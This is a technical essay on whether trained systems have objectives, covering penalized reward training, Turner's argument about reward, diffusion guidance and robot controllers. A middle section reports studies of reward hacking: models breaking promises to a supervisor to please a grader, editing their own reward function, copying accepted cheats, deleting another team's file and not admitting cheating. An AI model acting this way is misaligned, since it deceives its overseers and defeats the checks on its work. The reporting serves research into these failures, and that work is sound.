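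On the other reading, the model maximizes reward, limited by a penalty. Both readings give the same probabilities, so no number of samples from the three answers could show which is correct. But when we don't know the exact numbers, someone who thinks of the model as an updated predictor will expect something close to the original behaviour, while someone who thinks of it as a maximizer will expect the answer with the highest reward.

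Which guess is better depends on b. C becomes more likely than B when the difference in their rewards, 1, exceeds b log 3, which happens when b is below 0.91. Someone who always expects the highest-reward answer is right 98% of the time when b = 0.2, but only 34% of the time when b = 1, where B is the most likely answer.

On the Bayesian reading, if two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their original proportions for any b above zero, whereas reward maximization alone does not favour either. This difference matters for everything the reward does not measure, such as tone, or the steps of an argument when a program checks only the final answer.

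The maximization reading is more useful for finding what can go wrong. Consider a fourth answer that the original model would write once in a million times, but that gets a reward of 4 because of a flaw in the grader. After fine-tuning, its probability is about 1 in 40,000 with b = 1, 18% with b = 0.2, and above 99.9% with b = 0.1. The prior protects against rare exploits only while the gain from them is modest compared with b. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a finding that penalties for departing from the original model act like stopping training early and do not truly solve the problem. A larger reward model helped, but a larger language model did not.

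Whether a task is new to the model seems to matter too. The survey also describes work that attributes gains from reinforcement learning to ways of reasoning already present in the pretrained model, such as working in code, which fits the Bayesian reading well. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that the odd, sometimes nonsensical language that models come to use in their written reasoning arises on novel tasks, where the original model could not produce the required behaviour. Koller also proved that developers cannot limit this drift without limiting expected reward. On such tasks, the reward influences the result more, and the original model predicts it less well.

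The formula also gives a reward for any pair of models that assign every answer a nonzero probability. If the reward is b log(p/q), where p is the second model's probability for an answer, q is the first model's, and b is the weight of the penalty, then the second model is the optimum of penalized training that starts from the first. This objective is trivial because it is constructed from the two models themselves, unlike a reward model that the developers trained beforehand.

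### Turner's argument about reward

The formula describes where training would end on the prompts it covers, given enough time and a flexible enough network. It doesn't specify what the network computes or how the network will respond to a new kind of prompt. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people often overlook this distinction and assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward.

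His argument starts from what the number does in training. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, an agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward R, and its parameters change by

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

The gradient points towards making the action taken more likely, and the reward R determines the size of the step, so a reward of 2 causes a step twice as long as a reward of 1. The rule doesn't require the network to receive R as an input or to represent it.

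Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that pressing the button changes its network. By Turner's account, this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button, because thoughts about reward were not guiding it when it received the earlier rewards. If its plans aim at clean rooms, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the rooms dirty.

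Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A cleaning robot with a reward button would fit this definition if it reliably chose to press the button in a dirty room rather than clean a room where the button is disconnected. The definition concerns choices in situations that differ from training, so it avoids the problem of trivial objectives. It also doesn't require the agent to contain a search or an explicit representation of reward.

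Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's reason is that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Some reinforcement learners provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but only if they explore everything, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

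Turner concluded that developers should ask which behaviour a schedule of rewards will strengthen, instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. Christiano's induction relies on a benign overseer's ratings producing agents that seek high ratings. If Turner is right, the ratings do not by themselves produce such agents. But he limited his claim to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, and he noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change the situation in ways he had not analysed. He also expected intelligent agents to place some secondary value on reward, as many people do on pleasure.

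### Search, inner learning and selection

Some systems do maximize reward when they run, because their programmers wrote code that searches for high-reward outputs. A developer can leave the original model as it is, have it write n answers, score them with a reward model and return the best. In the example above, this returns C if any of the n answers is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 37. Training with b = 1 and b = 0.2, respectively, gives about the same probabilities. The whole system is a maximizer in the ordinary sense, and anyone can read its objective in the code, although the network inside it is only a predictor. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are harder to classify. They search ahead using a learned estimate of who will win, and Turner and his critics disagree about whether the target is the reward or only that estimate.

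A training method without search can also produce a network that learns from rewards by itself. For example, a machine might have two levers, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time. A simple network that takes no input, trained while the left lever is the better one, will keep pulling the left lever after someone swaps them. If a network instead sees its recent payouts, and the levers are swapped often during training, the best thing it can learn is a rule for detecting swaps. If a swap has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds are 0.73 after three failures in a row and 6.6 after four, so the network should change levers after the fourth, and it does this with its parameters frozen.

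This example is a good objection to any claim that policy gradients can only produce habits. Language models also receive feedback while they work, such as error messages and test results, so they have the information that such a rule needs. But in this example, getting high payouts is the task. The example therefore shows that a network can learn to act to increase a number it observes, but not whether it would still do so if increasing that number no longer accomplished the task.

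Selection also happens outside the training run. Developers try many algorithms, settings and versions of a model and keep those that score well, so they are themselves pursuing high reward. Turner's reply about red objects applies here too, but it is weaker when tasks are varied, because few things besides the grader's approval accompany every reward across mazes, sonnets and software. He conceded that a broad range of tasks might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, while it would strengthen each task-specific habit only occasionally.

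Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates a view between the two positions. A model has several motivations it might act on in a given situation, and training strengthens whichever one led to a high reward. To illustrate, we can treat the motivations as the options in the penalized formula. Suppose a model acts to complete the task 99% of the time and to satisfy the grader 1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio. If acting to satisfy the grader earns 0.05 more on average and b is 0.01, the odds of that motivation grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises to 60%. So whether reward becomes a target would depend on how common grader-focused thinking is at the start and how much reward it brings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

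### Turner's reply on reward hacking

Since 2022, language models have cheated in training and in tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a model converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. Turner objected in a later essay that the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. In reward optimization, the model tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner's earlier argument concerned only reward optimization, and he says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming.

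As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. By his count it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This is good evidence that those models, which had the opportunity, did not put reward above everything else. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a model chooses ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, and Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on that. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

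Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments, which was that an agent early in training has learned nothing about reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward until the agent already has other aims. But the text that language models learn from before reinforcement learning discusses reward and includes claims that clever AI systems try to maximize it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one. He would consider this prediction wrong if a trained system chose reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal.

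### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims to please its grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed. The researchers, mostly from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

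The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both sets also had to include both parties, because a model that learned only that the grader liked some coding style often inferred that users liked it too, and nobody could then tell whose preferences it was acting on. To check the method, the researchers built three models, one to act on the preferences of the grader, one on those of users and one on those of the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party for all three.

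They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
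|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. A fixed habit of finishing tasks cannot explain this difference, because both versions came from the same network and faced the same task. A wish to follow the developers cannot explain it either, because the late version went against what it had learned they wanted. In similar tests on pure style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the model also chose the grader's preferred option more often as the run went on. Its preference changed comparatively little when the documents instead described a conflict between what users and the leadership wanted.

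This is the best evidence so far against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only habits and task-specific aims. But it does not meet Turner's test, because the model completed the task by breaking its promise and did not tamper with any reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to its own parameters. Their experiment cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, which would behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

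The result may also be specific to certain kinds of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and the null result could come from a weaker method or less intensive training, but it counts against the claim that RLVR always makes a model seek reward.

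The reasoning that models write out supports the same conclusion as the o3 result. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at one in 39–42%. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, a block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose what the grader rewarded. Turner's caution about loose language applies to such remarks, but less to evidence from inside networks. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of its grader and that suppressing them changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so describing the model as representing its grader is more than a figure of speech.

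### From cheating to other misconduct

Several experiments have found that teaching a model to cheat on programming tests also changes its behaviour in other ways, so reward does more than strengthen the particular actions that earned it. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Swapping the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points before the training and by 86 after it. They also review earlier work in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave on unrelated prompts.

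One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheat is allowed, so that cheating no longer goes against what they ask for. This partly prevents the spread to other misconduct, even though the model can earn the same rewards for the same actions. What a model learns therefore depends on what the rewarded action meant in its context as well as on the size of the reward, which is close to what Turner argued. Models trained this way can still generalize badly.

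Cheating can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

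Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. An agent aiming only for acceptance should copy accepted cheats and avoid rejected ones, while a pure imitator should ignore the label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected, so imitation seems to account for much of the effect. Copying a specific trick can't explain all of it, though, because when given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The Bayesian reading explains this fairly naturally, since a teammate's cheat is evidence about what sort of work is done there, and a model that continues text plausibly will do more of the same.

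### Rates of cheating

Cheating rates vary greatly with the task and the instructions. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, guessing the answer from nearby data or altering the function that evaluates the work. Making the environments harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models succeeded at their tasks as often as before. If they had sought exploits for their own sake, we might expect more of them to have kept looking for exploits and failed their tasks.

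In 72% of the cheating runs in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This suggests that their safety training had made honest work their default only where it was feasible.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions can prevent cheating. It gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The harshest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with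 a warning than without one.

We cannot infer from the fall why the models complied, because the prompt changed both what the user wanted and what would count as success. An obedient model and a score-seeking one should both have stopped. Neither account easily explains the remaining 8.5%, unless the models expected to go undetected or had lost track of the rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute also found that all five models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

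The widest published comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

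| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers train all of these models with rewards, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. The highest cheating rate among the three Google models is almost eight times the lowest, which suggests that details of training matter a great deal, although the models also differ in size and age.

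The cheating rates measure conduct, not motive. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with a scorer, but also when it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. An agent could do this without having any concept of a grader, just by taking "free up space" too literally.

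A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous, because we would expect it both from an agent that does what its users intend and from one that has learned that graders punish cheating and suspects it is being tested. Late in its training, o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

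## Diffusion models

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, and so are many of the networks that now control robot arms. Their training objective is as clear as a text predictor's. But developers usually change how the trained model generates outputs, most often by adding guidance, which makes the resulting system's objective much harder to identify.

### Removing noise

During training, a program takes an example x, such as an image, and mixes it with random noise ε:

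z = αx + σε

The numbers α and σ, with α² + σ² = 1, set the proportions of data and noise in the mixture z. The program varies them so that some mixtures are almost clean and others are almost pure noise. The network receives z, the noise level and usually a prompt, and estimates the noise ε. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate.

The loss is lowest when the network guesses the average of all the noise that could have produced z, which is equivalent to guessing the average clean example. Suppose the data contain only the numbers −1 and 1, equally often, and z is 0.5. The best guess for the clean number is 0.17 if noise makes up 90% of the variance, and 0.9998 if it makes up 10%.

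To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise its network predicts, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. One standard sampler, DDIM, uses no randomness after the starting noise, while another, DDPM, adds fresh noise at every step. With a perfect network and very small steps, both produce outputs with the same distribution as the training data.

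An unguided diffusion model is no more a maximizer than a program that writes "tails" 30% of the time, because both sample from a distribution. The ideal noise estimate is −σ∇log p(z), where p(z) is the density of the noisy data, so removing noise moves the image towards more probable values. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which applied the technique to robots, describes generation as iterative optimization for this reason. But a program that maximized probability would return the most probable output every time. If the data follow a bell curve around 0, it would always return 0, whereas the diffusion sampler reproduces the whole curve.

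There may be no function for a diffusion model to maximize. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) points out that an ordinary network's estimates need not be the gradient of any function. They can fail the cross-derivative test at every noise level, even though the training loss has a gradient with respect to the network's weights.

### Guidance and the tilted distribution

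Images sampled in this plain way tend to be incoherent and to match their prompts poorly. Ho and Salimans' remedy was to train one network both with and without prompts, by hiding the prompt at random, and to exaggerate the difference between its two answers. At each step, the sampler follows

g × (direction with the prompt) + (1 − g) × (direction without it)

where g is the strength of the guidance. At g = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and at g = 3 it is three times the first direction minus twice the second. The gain can be large. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a strength of 1.5 improved one image model's FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 9.62 to 2.27.

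Many researchers took guided samples to follow the tilted distribution, which is proportional to

p(x|c)^g p(x)^(1−g)

where c is the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x)p(c|x)^g. If they were right, guidance would have a clear objective. The tilted distribution is what penalized-reward training aims at when the reward is log p(c|x), a measure of how recognizable the prompt is in the image, and the weight of the penalty is 1/g.

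The trouble is that the sampler follows guided directions at every noise level, and tilting a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from tilting it afterwards. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, use an example with bell curves centred on 0, with variance 1 given the prompt and 2 without it. At g = 3, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 should raise that to 1.5. The guided direction instead combines noisy curves with variances 2 and 3, which corresponds to a variance of

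1 / (3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2

At that noise level, guidance therefore steers towards a distribution that is too narrow. Bradley and Nakkiran solved the example exactly for both samplers:

| Variance of the outputs | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, 2/(g + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DDPM, (2 − 2^(2−2g))/(2g − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| DDIM, 2^(1−g) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance but different ones with it, and neither of those is the tilted distribution. Predicting what the system will produce therefore requires knowing which sampler it uses, as well as the network, the prompt and the guidance strength.

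Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, for very small steps, each guided DDPM step combines an ordinary denoising step for the prompt with a sharpening step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that drifts towards higher probability under a chosen distribution and, if it runs for long enough, samples from that distribution. Here the distribution is a tilted one with strength 2g − 1, which is 5 when g = 3. This is a real decomposition into parts whose targets we can write down in advance. But the sharpening target changes with the noise level, and the sampler takes only one step towards each version, so it may not reach any of them. The result also doesn't cover DDIM, which is more common.

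Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, give an example in which the supposed objective does not predict where samples end up. Suppose one class contains numbers from 1 to 2 and the other contains numbers from −2 to −1. Then p(c|x) is 1 for every number in the first class, so tilting leaves that class's distribution unchanged however large g is. They proved that strong guidance nevertheless pushes almost all samples towards 2, the edge farthest from the other class. On the way there, a sample moves outside the range of the data and then returns. A tiny error in the network's estimates outside that range can stop the sample from returning, which may be why very strong guidance distorts images.

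### An exact solution

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for where guided samples go, whereas the results above show only where they do not. The formula applies to a model in which the distribution for a prompt has several clusters and the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve. The paper uses this model because networks usually do worse without a prompt, so their unconditional output is a cruder approximation of the data.

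In one dimension, let the density given the prompt be half N(−3, 1) and half N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The unconditional density is N(0, 1), which we can call φ. The tilted distribution at g = 3 is easy to work out, because the conditional density equals φ(x)e^(−4.5) cosh 3x. Cubing it and dividing by φ(x)² gives

φ(x)e^(−13.5) cosh³ 3x = φ(x)e^(−13.5)(cosh 9x + 3 cosh 3x)/4

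The first term in the brackets produces bell curves at −9 and 9, and the second produces curves at −3 and 3 with less than a trillionth of the weight. The tilted distribution is therefore almost exactly half N(−9, 1) and half N(9, 1), and its density at x = 9 is ½ × 0.399 ≈ 0.20.

For the samples that guided DDIM actually produces, Pfrommer and colleagues noticed that the answer would be simple if the starting noise had variance g instead of 1. The outputs would then be half N(−9, 3) and half N(9, 3). Real starting noise is more concentrated around 0, so we have to reweight this mixture by how common each starting point really is. In one dimension paths cannot cross, so a point that starts at the 75th percentile of the wider noise also ends at the 75th percentile of the mixture. The weight is

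W(x) = √g × exp(−½(g − 1)[Φ⁻¹(F(x))]²)

where F(x) is the share of the mixture below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. At x = 9:

- F(9) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75, because half of the right-hand cluster and practically all of the left-hand one lie below 9.
- Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674, and its square is 0.455.
- W(9) = √3 × e^(−0.455) ≈ 1.10.
- The mixture's density at 9 is ½ × 0.230 = 0.115.
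- The density of guided samples is 1.10 × 0.115 ≈ 0.13.

The same steps give the densities nearby:

| x | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Guided samples | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Guidance exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster, moving it from 3 to around 8. It also pulls samples back towards the output produced by starting noise of exactly zero, which here is 0. The samples on the right have a median of 8.1, compared with 9 for those of the tilted distribution. The pull is limited, so samples keep some variety at any guidance strength.

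Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models. They used prompts whose images split about evenly between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right. As they increased the strength, more of the images were of the same kind as the one generated from nearly zero noise, but the other kind did not disappear. They attribute this shift to where sampling starts, and say the images that become more common need not fit the prompt any better.

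Their model requires the clusters and the unconditional curve to have the same spread, which they call unrealistic, and it assumes that the network has learned its task perfectly. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) gives a more general formula. It includes a correction that accumulates along the whole sampling path, so an output's probability depends partly on how the sampler reached it. We could still define the objective as the logarithm of whatever density results, but that would be trivial.

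The people who choose the guidance strength g have a clearer objective. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that practitioners who set g above 1 want visually convincing samples and do not need exact ones. They try several strengths and keep the one whose samples look best or have the best FID. Bradley and Nakkiran suggest two reasons why samples might look better at a higher strength, and they think both are likely. People may prefer the distorted distribution to the true one, and guidance may keep samples away from regions where the network's estimates are poor.

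### Guidance in text diffusion

Some language models also generate text by diffusion, starting with every token masked and revealing the tokens gradually in no fixed order. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves that guidance with perfect estimates samples the tilted distribution exactly when the text is one token long, but generally not when it is two tokens long.

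To see why, suppose all four two-word combinations of "red" and "blue" are equally likely without a prompt. Applying their formula with g = 2 gives:

| Text | With the prompt | Tilted distribution | Guided samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| red red | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| red blue | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| blue red | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| blue blue | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first word the sampler reveals, whichever position it is in, has a 70% chance of being "red", which guidance raises to 84%. If it is "red", the other word has a 57% chance of also being "red", which guidance raises to 64%. The guided sampler therefore produces "red" twice with a probability of about 0.84 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54. The tilted distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole texts, while the sampler sharpens them one word at a time. So the gap between guidance and its supposed objective isn't limited to images or continuous noise.

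### Fine-tuning on a reward

Developers can also train a diffusion model on an explicit reward, such as a reward model's score. Training on the reward alone gives a clear objective, but *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) notes that the model then diverges or collapses onto a single high-reward output. Developers therefore usually train toward the reward-tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of penalized language model training with a penalty weight of 1.

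Adding the penalty in the obvious way misses this target, as Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, proved. The penalty compares the new and old models from the same starting noise, and training cannot change how often each starting noise comes up. For example, a model might draw dogs facing left and right equally often, and the reward might be log 3 for right-facing dogs and 0 for the rest. The target is then 75% right-facing. How close the optimum comes depends on how much the starting noise already decides:

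| Effect of the starting noise | Right-facing dogs at the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Makes one direction 80% likely | 68% |
| Fixes the direction | 50% |

In the last case, training has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because they have no such starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve it by fine-tuning with a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much noise early in sampling that the final image is independent of the starting noise. The optimum is then exactly the reward-tilted distribution. An explicit reward can therefore restore a clear objective, but only if training uses the right sampler. *WTF?!* (2026) describes existing methods as sampling their target only approximately.

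Users can also leave the model unchanged and let the reward steer the sampler. Exact steering requires the average of e^(λr) over all the images that could grow from the current noisy one, where λ is the weight on the reward. That average is usually impossible to compute, so programs estimate it from a few images, often just one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the consequences. Take data from N(0, 1), λ = 1 and a reward of −(x − 3)², which is highest at 3:

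| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted distribution | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Guidance from one estimated image | 3.23 | 0.14 |
| Perfect reward maximizer | 3.00 | 0 |

The guided samples overshoot the point where the reward is highest, so neither a compromise between reward and realism nor pure reward maximization explains them. Using more images reduces the overshoot very slowly. The reward here is a simple parabola, and errors in the estimate cause the over-optimization, which previous researchers had attributed to the complexity of neural reward models.

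This kind of guidance can also fail to choose between distant alternatives. If the data form two equal, well-separated clusters and the reward is 0 in one and −R in the other, the reward has no slope within either cluster, so half of the samples end up in the worse one, however large R is. Generating n samples and keeping the best one finds the better cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or about 94% for n = 4. That probability does not depend on how much better the cluster is, whereas the reward-tilted distribution would put only 52% of samples there when λR is 0.1.

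In reinforcement learning, the training update may not follow the raw reward either. GRPO, for example, compares images made for the same prompt and rescales their scores. Two images with scores of 0.800 and 0.801 then affect the update as much as two with scores of 0 and 1. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced some reward hacking to exaggerating tiny differences in this way.

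The results are often visible. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that scores keep rising late in training while colours oversaturate and artifacts appear. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a model late in such training added unrequested people and drifted towards an animated style. Penalties for departing from the original model delayed these failures.

Much of the problem lies in the rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, where one image in each pair had obvious defects such as duplicated limbs. Depending on the model, the sound image scored higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The generator trained in the paper is not a diffusion model, but developers use several of the same rewards for diffusion.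 Training can therefore give a system a clearer objective while moving it further from what its designers want.

### Robots that sample their actions

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of robot movements the way a diffusion model generates an image. The robot observes the scene, starts from noise and denoises it into its next movements, having learned from human demonstrations. *Diffusion Policy* improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% over 15 tasks. *RoboFFT* (2026) lists later robot models, such as π0 and π0.5, that generate movements with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. With either method, the robot carries out the sequence its starting noise leads to, without having to compare possible movements and pick the best.

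The original argument for this design was that people solve the same task in different ways. If half of the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right, a network trained to predict the average movement will drive into it, while a sampler will pick a side. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks and found little support for it. Networks that predicted a single movement did about as well as samplers with the same architecture on most tasks, and lagged mainly on those that need high precision. The samplers' movements formed one cluster even in situations chosen for their ambiguity.

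Replacing the random starting noise with zeros also made little difference. On a tool-hanging task, the success rate was 78% with zeros, 80% with random noise and 76% with the average of 64 samples. Pan and colleagues attribute the samplers' advantage to computing a movement in several supervised steps, with noise added during training, which seems to keep movements plausible in unfamiliar situations. So these robots don't succeed because they match the demonstrators' whole distribution, even though the loss rewards doing so. The movements that led to the highest returns were also spread evenly among the samples, which suggests that the sampler doesn't favour the best ones.

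*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) finds the same lack of variety, with ten samples from one observation all following the same route, but treats it as a defect. A robot that has learned only one route around an obstacle may get stuck if someone blocks that route. Benchmarks that resemble the training data would seldom reveal this problem.

A diffusion policy can take in reward as a label. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, labels each movement in the training data as having a positive or negative advantage, depending on whether the results were better or worse than expected. The robot then generates movements conditioned on the label "Advantage: positive", and guidance can strengthen the label's influence. *Value as Memory* (2026), which uses a similar label, cites a proof that such conditioning improves a policy if movements with a higher advantage are more likely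 to count as good. But a movement just above the threshold gets the same label as one far above it, so the robot learns to produce good movements without searching for the best one.

Robotics researchers also still describe guidance by the distribution it is supposed to sample from. *ACG* (2025) defines the guided policy as a tilted product of the policies with and without the instruction. Guided samplers do not generally sample from that product, so a proof that the product improves on the original policy would not by itself show that the robot's behavior improves.

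The most direct way to add an objective is to compare samples. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) presents a robot model that generates several candidate movement sequences, predicts how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. This choice maximizes the network's own prediction of success. In training, giving good movements more weight improves the movements but makes the predictions overconfident, because the network then learns too little from failures. The method therefore applies those weights only to the movements and trains the predictions on successes and failures alike. Otherwise, generating more candidates would give the robot more chances to find a bad movement with a mistakenly high prediction.

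## Classical robot controllers

Engineers wrote rules to control robots long before robots learned movements from demonstrations. These hand-written controllers often have no objective, although they should be the easiest systems to search for one because anyone can read them line by line. The designer wanted the robot to settle, or to do things in the right order, and wrote a rule that achieves this without scoring anything.

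### Kalman's inverse problem

The simplest such rule is a feedback loop, which measures how far a system is from its target and pushes back. Let x be that distance, x′ its rate of change and u the push. A stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, and a simple model of this kind of system is

x′ = x + u

With the rule u = −kx, this becomes x′ = (1 − k)x, so the system returns to its target whenever the gain k is above 1. With k = 1.5 it closes 39% of the remaining distance each second, and with k = 3 it closes 86%.

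This rule does not include a cost. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of finding every cost for which a given control rule is optimal, and considered quadratic costs with constant coefficients. In the example, the cost could be the total over time of qx² + u², where u² measures effort and q sets how heavily distance from the target counts.

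To find the q that fits a given k, we can try q = k² − 2k. The quantity kx² changes at the rate 2kx(x + u), and adding this rate to the cost gives a perfect square:

qx² + u² + 2kx(x + u) = (u + kx)²

If the system starts at x₀ and ends at its target, kx² falls by kx₀² in total. The total cost is therefore kx₀² plus the total of (u + kx)², which is lowest when u = −kx throughout. So among all the ways of reaching the target, the rule is the cheapest if

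q = (k − 1)² − 1

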